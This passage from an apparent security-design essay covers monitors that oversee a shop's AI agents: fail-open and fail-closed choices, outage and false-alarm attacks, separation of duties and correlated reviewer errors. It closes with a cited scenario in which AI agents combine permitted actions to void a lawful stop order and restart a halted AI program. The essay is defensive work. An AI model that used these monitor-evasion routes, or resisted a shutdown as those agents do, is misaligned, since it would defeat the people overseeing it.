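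This concern applies to every vendor of language models, so it isn't evidence against Anthropic in particular, but it is a good reason for the shop to control when updates take effect. A shop that runs its own copy of the model can test a new version first and keep the old one in case of trouble. If the vendor runs the model, the monitor's behaviour may change at a time the shop didn't choose.

### A monitor for the monitor

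The owner could add a second monitor that watches the first and can overrule it. But an attacker who takes control of the second monitor gains the first one's authority, so the second monitor replaces the first as the most valuable target.

The earlier calculation applies again, with the first monitor in the place of the agents. Suppose attackers capture the first monitor with probability q₁, and an honest second monitor catches a fraction d of those captures before they do harm. If attackers capture the second monitor with probability q₂, their overall chance of gaining control is

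q₂ + (1−q₂)q₁(1−d)

This is lower than q₁ only if

q₂ < q₁d / (1−q₁(1−d))

If the first monitor's chance of capture (q₁) is 3% and the second monitor's chance of catching that capture (d) is 90%, the second monitor helps only if its own chance of capture is below about 2.7%. If both run on the same language model, text that misleads the first may also mislead the second, and d could be much lower. With d at 10%, the limit falls to about 0.3%. Each added monitor that can change or switch off the one below it must be harder to capture than that one, so the chain must end with something that doesn't rely on another monitor for its safety.

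Where an exact rule exists, such as a payment limit or a list of registered suppliers, it is best to end the chain of monitors with a verifiable component. Someone must still be able to change the rule when the shop takes on a new supplier. Anderson's panel also relied on people, since it wanted fully cleared staff to write the security core in a secure environment.

People are better suited to approving changes to a monitor than to approving an agent's commands, because the changes are much rarer (the shop might make two a month). But rarity alone doesn't make people careful, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. An approver who knows why the shop needs the change, and who would suffer if it were wrong, would probably do better, although attackers can still trick or bribe that person.

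Mutual checks avoid having anyone at the top, but they work only if each side has limited power over the other. If two monitors can switch each other off, an attacker who captures either one can use it to disable the other. If each must agree to any change in the other's settings, an attacker with a stolen administrator account can't change one monitor's settings without also misleading the other. This rule protects the monitors' settings but not their judgment. The same fault in both monitors could also make each refuse repairs to the other, and a person would then have to overrule them.

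All three endings therefore leave some authority with people. A verifiable component leaves them the fewest decisions, so the shop should use one for every rule it can state exactly. It can then divide the power to change those rules among several people, so that an attacker can't change them with one stolen account.

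## Failing open and failing closed

Dividing the power to change a monitor's rules doesn't help when the monitor stops responding. The shop's enforcement point may then be holding a $48,000 payment with no verdict on it. A system fails open if it lets actions proceed when it can't complete the check, and fails closed if it blocks them. The owner has to choose between the two in advance, because the enforcement point is a simple program that can't judge payments.

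A check can fail in several ways, each with its own complication:

| Failure | What the enforcement point receives | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | An error, or nothing | The same action may crash the monitor again on a retry |
| Timeout | Nothing within the time allowed | A "block" may arrive after the action has run |
| Unreadable answer | Text that is neither "allow" nor "block" | A language model can produce this without any fault in the software |
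| Overload | Answers to some requests but not others | Whoever causes the overload may influence which requests get no answer |
| Lost connection | Nothing | The monitor is still running, so its own records may show no fault |

Owners sometimes choose between failing open and failing closed without realising it. A program that looks for the word "block" in the monitor's answer and allows everything else fails open whenever the answer is garbled.

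A monitor can also answer on time without finishing its check. ControlPlane's *Kyverno End User Threat Model and Hardening Guide* (2026) describes a setting that lets Kyverno, the Kubernetes policy product, admit software without verifying its signature if it can't reach the server that stores the signatures, even though Kyverno itself is running normally. The shop's monitor would have the same weakness if it approved payments whenever the purchase order database was down.

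### Wrong verdicts and safe states

The choice between failing open and failing closed has no effect when a working monitor makes a wrong decision, such as approving a forged invoice. According to Kubernetes, its statistics label each rejected request to show whether the webhook refused it or the call to the webhook failed. An owner who confused the two might respond to an outage by loosening the rules, which would not restore the monitor.

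Failing closed is different from being "fail-safe", an engineering term for a system that goes to its least dangerous state when something breaks. For a train, that state is usually a standstill, so a loss of air pressure applies the brakes. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its controls have to keep working after a fault.

Some of the shop's tasks, like the aircraft's flight, are unsafe to stop partway through. If the monitor crashes after the deployment agent has switched off the fraud check, failing closed blocks the step that would switch the check back on. The safe response is to let the agent finish or have the deployment system undo the whole update.

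### What an outage costs

Suppose the monitor is sent 10,000 actions a day and is available 99.9% of the time. It is down for about 86 seconds a day, and about 10 actions arrive during that time. The operator either runs those 10 unreviewed or blocks them.

If faults are random, failing open seems to add little harm. Suppose one in 1,000 proposed actions is harmful, which comes to 10 harmful actions a day, and the monitor catches 90% of them. Even without faults, the monitor misses one a day, or 365 a year. Failing open lets through about three more a year.

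Failing closed also seems to cause fairly little disruption. It blocks about 10 actions a day on average, nearly all of them harmless. By comparison, a monitor with this workload would wrongly block about 40 actions a day if it had the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic found in its earlier tests. But outages tend to come in long stretches, and 99.9% availability allows for nearly nine hours of downtime a year. If that came all at once, it would affect about 3,650 actions.

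These averages don't apply when an attacker can cause the outage. If the monitor fails open, the attacker can wait until a forged invoice is about to reach it and then cause an outage. The monitor's 90% catch rate falls to zero for that invoice, or to 45% if the attacker succeeds in causing the outage only half the time. A ten-second outage would be enough, and would lower the day's availability by only about 0.01 percentage points.

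Failing closed stops the forged payment but gives the same attacker a way to stop every agent. Anyone who can keep the monitor down for a day can block all 10,000 actions, including refunds, payments to suppliers and security fixes.

An attacker who causes an outage gets some of the benefits of capturing the monitor. If the system fails open, any harmful action an agent proposes will run, which gives the attacker much of the power of controlling a monitor that approves actions. If it fails closed, the attacker gets the power of controlling a monitor that halts actions, though the outage usually stops good and bad actions alike. Disrupting a monitor may also be much easier than taking control of it.

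Failing open is more dangerous when an approval grants a permission the agent otherwise lacks, as it does in Codex. If such a system failed open, an outage would remove the sandbox's limits as well as the review.

### A rule for each type of action

The shop doesn't have to make one choice for everything. Let h be the chance that an unreviewed action of a given type is harmful, H the cost if it is, and D the cost of waiting until the monitor returns. Blocking is the better choice when

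hH > D

or, equivalently, when h is greater than D/H. (Strictly, h should count only the harm that the monitor would have caught, because waiting for its verdict wouldn't prevent the rest.)

With some invented costs for an outage of one hour, the rule gives these limits:

| Action | Cost if harmful | Cost of waiting an hour | Block if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the status of one order | $5 | $1 | 20% |
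| Refund $150 | $150 | $1 | 0.7% |
| Pay a supplier $50,000 | $50,000 | $10 | 0.02% |
| Make a routine change to the website's code | $200,000 | $100 | 0.05% |
| Fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting | $200,000 | $10,000 | 5% |

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the shop should block supplier payments and routine code changes during an outage and let the other three proceed.

But the chance of harm may be much higher during an outage than on an ordinary day, because attackers cause some outages to get harmful actions through. Suppose attackers cause one outage in five, and one action in ten is harmful during those outages. The overall chance of harm is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 2.1%. That is 21 times the ordinary rate of 0.1%, so the shop should now block refunds during an outage. An owner who estimates h from normal days will fail open too often.

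The rule also treats each action separately. A single unreviewed refund can cost the shop $150, but a misled support agent could issue 100 of them in an hour, costing it $15,000. A cap on total refunds during an outage would limit this loss. But the cost of blocking may also rise faster than the number of blocked actions, since a shop that can't do anything for a day may lose customers for good.

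Blocking payments for only the first hour of an outage would be a mistake if an attacker knew the rule, because the attacker would then know how long the outage had to last. An owner might want such a rule because waiting does more harm as an outage continues. The supervised agent also should not decide which type an action belongs to. A misled deployment agent could describe a harmful change as an urgent fix, and the change would run without review.

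### Browsers and revoked certificates

For years, web browsers failed open when they checked website certificates. A certificate proves a website's identity by tying the site's name to a cryptographic key. If someone steals the key, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke the certificate before it expires. Browsers checked the authority's server to see whether a certificate was still valid, and if they received no response, they accepted it.

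Adam Langley, an engineer who worked on Google's Chrome browser, argued that this made the check worthless. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the traffic between a user and the website, and an attacker who can do that can usually block the request to the authority too. His ImperialViolet post *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because it may work 99% of the time but fails when the user needs it.

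Langley didn't want browsers to fail closed either. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often block other traffic until a guest logs in, so the browser couldn't reach the authority and would reject the login page. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) adds that if every browser failed closed, taking down one authority's server would take down a large number of websites. Attackers would then target those servers, and it was unclear whether the authorities could afford to defend them. A monitor has the same problem if its failure stops every agent.

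Chrome instead began sending browsers a list of the more important revocations through its update system. An attacker can block these updates too, but has to do so continuously from the moment of revocation, whereas a live revocation check only has to be blocked during the attack.

Langley did find a use for a check that fails open. A criminal who emails someone a malicious program usually doesn't control that person's internet connection, so the computer can usually still check whether the certificate used to sign the program has been revoked. Failing open is much less dangerous when the attacker can't interfere with the check. A stranger who emails the shop a forged invoice can't access the connection between the enforcement point and the monitor, but may still be able to overload the monitor, since it has to process whatever people send.

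Browsers have since moved further away from live queries. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* says Mozilla wants Firefox to fail closed "to the greatest extent possible". Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a compressed list of every revocation recorded in the public certificate logs, about four million, whereas Chrome's list covers about 1% of revocations. Firefox stores its list on the user's computer and updates it every 12 hours, downloading about 300 kilobytes a day. With a complete local list, the browser can nearly always finish the check, so it rarely has to choose between failing open and failing closed, though its information may be half a day old.

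Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, switched off its live certificate-status service (OCSP) in August 2025. At its peak, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown, because the authority could learn from each request which website someone was visiting.

Shorter certificate lifetimes make revocation less important. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made 160-hour certificates available to everyone. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that a stolen key could otherwise remain useful for up to 90 days. The 160-hour certificates are optional, but industry rules will limit all certificates to 47 days from March 2029, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

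The shop could treat its agents' credentials the same way. Suppose each credential lasts an hour, and the monitor renews it every ten minutes unless it has found a problem. An outage of less than 50 minutes then stops no agents, and an attacker who blocks the monitor can keep a misled agent working for an hour at most. This arrangement fails closed, but only after a delay the owner has chosen. It suits suspending an agent better than allowing a single payment, because a misled payments agent can do a lot of damage in an hour.

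### The failure setting in Kubernetes

Kubernetes lets the owner choose whether each webhook fails open or closed. With the "Ignore" setting, the API server lets a request continue if the call to the webhook fails or times out. With "Fail", the default, it rejects the request. The time limit defaults to 10 seconds and can be set from 1 to 30 seconds. If it is too short, an ordinary slow response can count as a failure.

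Gatekeeper, another product that enforces rules on Kubernetes clusters, uses "Ignore" by default. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* explains that the product relies on a later audit to find anything that got through during an outage. That works reasonably well for a missing label but badly for a program that copies card numbers, which may have finished before the audit finds it.

ControlPlane, a security company, rates "Ignore" as a high-severity threat in clusters where Kyverno is the main safeguard. An attacker may be able to stop Kyverno without breaking into it, by using up the computing resources it depends on. Every request during the outage then goes through without a check. ControlPlane recommends "Fail" for live systems and three running copies of each Kyverno component. It also lists a high-impact risk under "Fail": if Kyverno stops, nobody can create anything in the cluster.

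Running several copies helps less than it would if they failed independently. Three independent copies, each available 99.9% of the time, would all be down together for about 0.03 seconds a year. Gatekeeper lists several things that real copies may share, such as a physical machine, a network switch or a power supply. Copies of an AI monitor also share a model, so an input that crashes one may crash them all.

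#### Checks that prevent their own repair

Failing closed can also stop a system from recovering. Gatekeeper's documentation gives the example of a cluster that has lost all its nodes, the machines that run its programs, including Gatekeeper. The cluster needs a new node, but the API server won't add one without a response from Gatekeeper, which can't run without a node.

Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a similar loop between two webhooks that check each other's programs. If both stop at once, neither can start again. Two AI monitors that had to approve each other's restarts would have the same problem.

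An administrator can normally break these loops by deleting the webhook's configuration, because Kubernetes doesn't send changes to webhook configurations through webhooks. Gatekeeper's documentation warns that a program responsible for making sure the webhook exists may interfere with this recovery. ControlPlane points out that the exemption also leaves the configurations unprotected by Kyverno's rules, so anyone with permission to edit them can switch off Kyverno's checks. The owner of a system that fails closed needs a way to disable it in an emergency, and has to guard that ability as carefully as the check itself.

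#### Different settings for different checks

The Kubernetes documentation suggests a compromise in which critical checks fail closed and less important ones fail open. In one configuration it describes, most requests go to a webhook that fails open. Changes to people's permissions go to a second webhook that fails closed, although users with a special "breakglass" permission can bypass it. This is close to the rule hH > D, with permission changes in the part of the table where harm is severe.

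For webhooks that modify requests, Kubernetes instead recommends failing open and then having a validating check inspect the final result. If a modifier that adds a required security setting is down, requests that already include the setting go through, and the validating check refuses the rest. In the shop, a monitor that removes customers' addresses from outgoing reports could also fail open, as long as a simple program then refused any report that still contained an address.

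### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with no attacker involved. Falcon monitors a computer for signs of an attack and can block malicious programs. It runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see and control nearly everything.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that had 21 fields, while Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. A rule released on July 19 required Falcon to check that field, which made it try to read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

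CrowdStrike had a program that checked new rules before release, but it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values, so it approved the faulty rule. A second check adds little if it relies on the same mistaken assumption as the first. The company hadn't released the rule in stages. If it had sent the rule to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

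The affected computers made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many of them ran critical services. Channel Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. About 99% of Falcon installations were back online by July 29, ten days after the outage.

The crash stopped everything, as failing closed would, but nobody had chosen that outcome. Setting Windows to continue without Falcon wouldn't have helped, because the crash also stopped Windows, which would have had to apply the setting. An owner can choose between failing open and failing closed only if the enforcement point survives the monitor's failure. The shop should therefore run the monitor's model separately from the small program that acts on its verdicts.

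Microsoft is trying a similar separation. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel, like ordinary applications. Channel Dive describes the project as still in its early stages and reports experts' concerns about what security products would lose. Outside the kernel, a product may detect a malicious program only after it has started, and malware has a better chance of disabling the product. Less authority would make a monitor's crash less damaging, but it could also make the monitor slower and easier to disable.

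### The Triton intrusion

Chemical plants and refineries often have a safety system, separate from their ordinary controls, that returns the process to a safe state or shuts it down if conditions become dangerous. In 2017, attackers got into the safety system of an industrial plant and tried to reprogram its controllers with malware known as Triton.

Some of the controllers detected a problem and entered a "failed safe state", which shut the plant down. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the security company FireEye found this happened after a check on the program code in the controllers' redundant processors. According to Security Affairs' *Triton malware*, FireEye thought, with moderate confidence, that the attackers shut the plant down by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage.

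If FireEye was right, failing closed worked well. The attackers may have wanted a safety system that appeared normal but wouldn't act in an emergency. Instead, their mistake stopped the plant, and the resulting investigation uncovered the intrusion. If the controller had kept running after the failed check, the attackers might have been able to continue.

But the shutdown was expensive. MITRE records that the plant's operations paused for more than a week. Attackers who only wanted to stop production would have succeeded by triggering the same response. The plant's owner could reasonably accept that risk, because losing a week's production is much less serious than an explosion. The shop has to make the same comparison with lower stakes, and for an order lookup, shutting down would do more harm than it prevents.

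Stopping was also possible at this plant because engineers had designed a safe way to shut it down. AI agents often have no equivalent. Before an owner makes a monitor fail closed, someone should work out what state each agent would leave behind if it stopped at any given point in its work.

### Provoked false alarms

An attacker can also block legitimate work while the monitor is running normally. The monitor reads outside material, and anyone who influences that material may be able to make a harmless action look dangerous. For instance, a rival of one of the shop's suppliers might benefit if the monitor kept blocking payments to that supplier.

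This gives the attacker something close to the power of a captured halter, and it can be more precise than an outage, blocking payments to one supplier while all the others go through. It is also harder to recognise, because the monitor responded on time and the shop's records show an ordinary refusal rather than a failure. Neither the open nor the closed setting applies.

If the owner sets a monitor to block actions at a lower level of suspicion, real attacks are less likely to get through, but attackers can trigger false alarms more easily. The damage from a false alarm depends on how the monitor responds. Wrongly refusing one payment does limited damage, but if the monitor suspends an agent after three refusals, an attacker can stop all of that agent's work with three false alarms. Designers of AI reviewers therefore have to be careful about how they handle repeated denials.

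False alarms can also make a later attack easier. After hundreds of them, an owner may relax the rules, exempt a supplier from review or switch the monitor off. Many users of Claude Code turned off its approval prompts because they were inconvenient, even without an attacker provoking them. The shop should therefore investigate a sudden rise in refusals before loosening any controls, and check whether the refused actions have a common source.

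### Responses between open and closed

The shop can do something other than allow or block everything when the monitor gives no answer.

| Response | What keeps working | What an attacker gains by causing an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over to a person | Everything, but slowly | A check that may be less attentive |
| Drop to read-only | Lookups | Delay, and possibly unreviewed access to data |
| Queue | Nothing until the monitor returns | Delay, followed by a backlog |
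| Use a simpler backup check | Actions that fit fixed rules | Any harmful action that those rules allow |

**Handing over to a person** works well for the 10 actions a day that go unanswered at 99.9% availability, but not for a long outage. One person approving 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each. Anthropic's testers did much worse than the automated check even with far fewer prompts to answer. An attacker who expects the shop to hand over to people may cause an outage to get the weaker check. The shop could avoid this by sending only the expensive actions to a person and blocking the rest.

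**Dropping to read-only** lets agents look things up but not change anything. It protects the shop's money and website, and staff can still answer many customers' questions. It doesn't protect private data, because a misled support agent could still read every customer's record. Read-only mode should also prevent agents from sending anything outside the shop and limit how many records they can read. The owner must also decide who may end read-only mode, which is part of the separation of duties.

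**Queueing** holds actions until the monitor is back, so nothing runs without review. It suits supplier payments, which can usually wait a few hours. It works poorly for an agent that needs the result of one action to choose the next, because the agent has to stop until the monitor returns.

The backlog can last much longer than the outage. At 10,000 actions a day, about 417 arrive every hour. If the monitor can review 500 an hour, it can work through only 83 backlogged actions in that time, so the backlog from a one-hour outage takes about five hours to clear. An attacker who causes another outage before then can keep the queue growing. Circumstances may also change while an action waits. For example, the shop may pay an invoice by hand, so the enforcement point should check that a payment is still due before releasing it.

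**A simpler backup check** allows the most routine work to continue. The shop could use a short program that permits payments of up to $500 to registered suppliers if there is a matching purchase order. Kubernetes has built-in rules that can serve this purpose, which run inside the API server and need no separate program. ControlPlane recommends them as a layer of protection independent of Kyverno, and Kubernetes advises owners to use them instead of webhooks whenever possible. A second language model would be a poorer backup, particularly if it came from the same vendor and ran on the same servers, because one fault could stop both.

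The backup has to withstand attacks on its own, since anyone who can cause an outage can make the shop rely on it. Suppose an attacker controls a registered supplier's account and can produce small invoices that match real purchase orders. With no limit on the total, 100 payments of $500 would cost the shop $50,000. A limit of $2,000 per outage would help, but an attacker who caused ten outages could still take $20,000. The shop should apply the limit to the whole month, so that causing more outages doesn't increase the total an attacker can take.

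## Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. The limit on the backup check protects the shop's money only while nobody can change that limit. If one account can raise the limit, register a new supplier and switch the monitor back on, a thief needs to steal only that account.

Duties can be divided in two ways. One requires two parties to approve the same act, as with a safe-deposit box that opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's. Computer scientists were recommending this for software by the 1970s, because an attacker who tricks or bribes one party still lacks the other's approval.

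In the other form, different parties carry out different steps. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson described how businesses use this separation to prevent fraud. One person authorises a purchase order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises the payment. A forged invoice then fails unless someone also fakes the records of the order and the delivery. Clark and Wilson added that anyone permitted to create or certify a procedure for changing the company's data should not be allowed to run it.

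Separation of duties is control AC-5 in NIST's catalogue of security controls. Under it, organisations list the duties that need separating and set people's access to match. For example, the people who administer access permissions should not also administer the audit records. The aim is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", so the control does not guarantee protection against two people who conspire.

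Separation of duties requires both of the shop's monitors to approve a payment. Redundancy can look similar but may make an attack easier. If either monitor can approve a payment alone, the shop can keep working when one crashes, but an attacker has two monitors to try and needs only one.

Separation of duties also differs from least authority, which NIST lists as AC-6. Suppose the owner gives one employee the job of registering suppliers and paying them. The employee needs both permissions, so the arrangement satisfies least authority, but the employee can still invent a supplier and pay it. Separation of duties would require the owner to split the job.

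### The duties around the shop's monitor

At least seven duties around a monitor can go to different holders. The shop could divide them as follows:

| Duty | Holder in the shop | What an attacker who controls only this duty can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | The payments agent | Propose a forged payment, which the monitor may refuse |
| Judging | The monitor | Approve a harmful payment if the agent proposes one |
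| Executing | The enforcement point | Send any payment that the bank will accept |
| Writing policy | The owner and the accountant, jointly | Loosen a rule, which moves no money by itself |
| Keeping logs | A server that adds entries but can't alter old ones | Leave out or invent records |
| Halting | The monitor, or any employee on duty | Stop the agents' work |
| Restarting | The owner and the accountant, jointly | Bring a misled agent back into service |

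Execution is the weakest row, because the enforcement point can complete a payment alone. The shop could ask its bank to require both the enforcement point and the monitor to sign the amount and payee of each payment. An attacker who captured the enforcement point would still need the monitor's signature.

Neither the payments agent nor the monitor should hold the bank credential. The agent could use it to pay people without the monitor's approval, and the monitor could use it to make payments the agent never proposed.

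The enforcement point should send the log server a record of each payment it makes, and the monitor should separately send the log server a record of each verdict. The accountant can then compare both sets of records with the bank's statement.

Halting and restarting need different rules because mistakes in them have different consequences. Any one employee should be able to halt the payments agent, since a needless halt usually wastes a few hours, while a missed one could cost $500,000 in a day. Restarting should need two people, because an attacker who has just misled the agent would want a quick restart, and a hurried employee acting alone might allow one.

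Splitting duties by the size of an action also requires a running total. If payments above $10,000 require a second approval, an attacker can divide a forged $48,000 invoice into five payments of $9,600 to avoid this. The enforcement point should therefore add up the shop's payments to each supplier over the month and require the second approval when the total passes the limit.

### How many reviewers an attacker must capture

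Suppose n reviewers judge each payment, and the enforcement point releases it when at least k approve. An attacker captures each reviewer independently with probability p. The attacker needs at least k captured reviewers to force an approval and at least n − k + 1 to block a payment, since that leaves fewer than k honest reviewers.

The chance of capturing at least m of the n reviewers is

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from m to n

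where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i reviewers from n. With p = 5%, this gives:

| Approvals needed | Chance the attacker can force an approval | Chance the attacker can block a payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

Requiring both of two reviewers to approve makes a forced approval 20 times less likely but nearly doubles the chance that an attacker can block payments. Requiring two of three improves on a single reviewer in both respects, so it suits supplier payments, where a wrong approval and a long blockage both do harm. For halting an agent, the "1 of 2" row is better, because a captured employee can't stop an honest one from pressing the button.

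Uncaptured monitors also make mistakes. If each one misses 10% of harmful payments, a single monitor approves 14.5% of them, counting both captures and misses. Requiring approval from both of two monitors would let through 2.1%, and requiring it from two of three would let through 5.7%, as long as the mistakes are independent. Ordinary misses account for most of these approvals, so the owner may gain more from making monitors more accurate than from guarding them better.

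Adding monitors also changes the number of false alarms. At the earlier rate of 0.4%, one monitor would wrongly refuse about 40 of 10,000 harmless actions. Requiring approval from both of two monitors would raise that to about 80, because either one could block an action. Requiring approval from two of three would lower it to fewer than one, because two monitors would have to wrongly refuse the same action.

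All of these figures assume that the component that counts the approvals hasn't been compromised. An attacker who controls it doesn't need to compromise any of the reviewers. NIST's guidance on filtering data between networks addresses a similar concern. It recommends that the process that passes data from one set of filters to the next not filter anything itself and be as simple as possible. The shop's vote counter should likewise only confirm who approved which payment.

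### Captures with a common cause

The assumption of independence is doing most of the work in the table. A common-cause failure is one fault or attack that defeats several safeguards at once. Let β be the fraction of captures that hit every reviewer together, with the rest striking each reviewer separately. The chance of capturing both reviewers is then approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If a tenth of captures hit both, βp is 0.5% and the second term is about 0.2%, so the total is about 0.7% rather than 0.25%. The total rises quickly with β:

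| Share of captures that hit both reviewers | Chance of capturing both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 0.30% |
| 10% | 0.70% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 5% |

Adding reviewers doesn't help much once common causes dominate. With β at 10%, requiring all three reviewers to approve gives the attacker a 0.51% chance instead of the 0.0125% in the earlier table. With ten reviewers, the chance would still be about 0.5%, because βp doesn't shrink as n grows. At that point the owner should look for what the reviewers have in common.

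The common cause can also be the attacker. Suppose a skilled group targets the shop in one year out of ten and captures any given reviewer half the time, and nobody else succeeds. The chance of losing a particular reviewer in a year is still 5%, but the chance of losing both is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. That is ten times what it would be if the captures were independent, even though the two reviewers share no hardware or software. An attacker who has captured one reviewer is probably among the more skilled, and has a good reason to keep working on the second.

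### What AI reviewers share

Two AI reviewers can share a model, a vendor, a prompt or a view of the action. If an invoice's wording misleads one copy of a model into accepting it, a second copy will probably accept it too. A harmful update or a stolen vendor account could affect two different models from the same vendor. A mistake in a shared prompt, such as an exemption that the owner wrote too broadly, affects any model that follows the prompt.

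Under NIST's standard, independent filters should have different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes. Two monitors from different vendors would not meet that standard if both opened invoices with the same library, because a flaw in the library would affect both.

Language models can also make similar mistakes without sharing any code. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different companies, on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and was highest for GPT-4o and Claude, at 0.82. The researchers then removed questions whose answers they suspected some models had seen in training, but the average on the remaining 414 was almost the same, at 0.78. They cite a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and conclude that asking all three models is only marginally more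 informative than asking one.

A second monitor would add little if its misses were correlated with the first monitor's to the same degree. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful payments. If the correlation between their misses is r, the chance that both miss the same payment is 0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9. That chance is 1% if the misses are independent, 1.9% to 3.7% for correlations in the human range (0.1 to 0.3), and 7.9% for a correlation of 0.77.

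The figure for monitors could be quite different. Reviewing payments is a different task from forecasting, and forecasters' errors are correlated partly because they all fail to predict the same surprising events. The human range also comes from earlier research on different questions. These figures do not measure how often an attack on one model works on another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, so changing vendors should help somewhat. But agreement was also higher between more accurate models, so an owner who picks the two best models available may get two that miss the same things. The researchers note that some wrong answers are closer to correct than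 others, which could lead more accurate models to choose the same wrong answer.

The safest second reviewer may be something other than a language model, such as the purchase order lookup. A person is also very different from a model, but people who approve out of habit add little, as Anthropic found in its experiment.

### Bybit

In February 2025, attackers stole $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the figure given in Modern Consensus' *North Korean Hackers ‘Industrialized’ Crypto Theft*. Several people had to approve the transfer, but they all relied on the same wallet software, from an outside supplier, to see what they were approving. The attackers had tampered with that software so that it displayed a routine transfer while the approvers signed a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

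Bybit required separate approvals, but the approvers all viewed the transaction through the same display. For this attack, β was effectively 100%, and requiring twice as many signatures would not have helped if the extra signers had also relied on that display. The attackers did not have to bribe the approvers or steal their keys, and each approver could honestly report having checked the transfer.

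As a remedy, at least one approver could read the transaction on a separate device with different software. But people find raw cryptocurrency transaction data hard to interpret, and an approver who can't interpret it will tend to rely on the convenient display. A program can compare every field without fatigue, provided it receives the transaction itself.

Even if the shop has two excellent monitors, anyone who misleads the payments agent can mislead both when they read only the agent's summary of each payment. The enforcement point should give each monitor the exact payment order it will send to the bank. Each monitor should also fetch the supplier's record itself, preferably from a different system, since a false account number in a shared database would deceive both.

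### Binance

The $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026 was about four times as large. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) traces the theft to June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who they worked with.

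In September the attackers approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and used a coding test to get malware onto the engineer's computer. On October 20 they used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, in the first four minutes, then moved on to others.

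Binance's internal AI tool helped the attackers move from one employee's computer to others, but they didn't need it to approve the transfers. The tool was not a monitor, so the theft is not an example of a captured AI monitor, but it does show what can happen when a single service can complete a valuable action for anyone with the right credentials.

The money was in five wallets, but this gave little protection because the attackers could reach all of them through the signing service. The shop would have the same weakness if it kept its money in five bank accounts and gave one enforcement point the credentials for all of them.

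A rule requiring approval from two wallet developers might not have stopped the attackers either, since they controlled two developers' systems. Developers on one team tend to share tools and server access, so a better second approver would come from another department and work on a machine those tools can't reach. The attackers spent five months preparing and might have tried to compromise that person too, but they would have needed a new way in, which would have given Binance another chance to catch them.

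The duty to halt matters as well. Unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). A person with the power to halt withdrawals probably couldn't have reacted within the first four minutes but could have acted well before the end. A separate program that capped hourly withdrawals could have acted sooner, unless the stolen credentials also let the attackers raise the cap.

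### Stopping, restarting and recovering

An attacker can undo a halt by restarting what someone stopped. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) examines this problem in a much larger system than the shop's. In its scenario, a government has lawfully ordered a high-risk AI program to stop, but AI agents run much of the infrastructure that must keep it stopped. Five agents each have a narrow job, and none is supposed to be able to overrule the government.

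Two combinations of permitted actions defeat the stop:

- The scheduling agent labels the program critical and creates a standby copy, which the stop order doesn't cover. The continuity agent, whose job is to keep critical programs running, then starts the copy.
- The planning agent labels the program critical. The cyber defence agent flags the official who issued the order as suspicious, and the flag makes the order void. The continuity agent then restarts the original program.

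No agent can do this alone from the normal starting state, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can. A reviewer who checked each agent separately from that state would find nothing wrong. The agents also don't need to conspire, since each might be following a reasonable local policy.

Dividing permissions among agents therefore adds no protection by itself. Sahoo and Shenk point out that if the rules check only the state of the system, and not who brought it about, a group of agents can reach exactly what a single agent with all the group's permissions could reach. Separation of duties needs a rule about identity, such as one that stops an agent from acting on a condition it created. Even that only raises the number of agents needed to get the same result. The scheduling agent could no longer copy a program that it had labelled critical itself, but it could still copy one that the planning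 agent had labelled critical.

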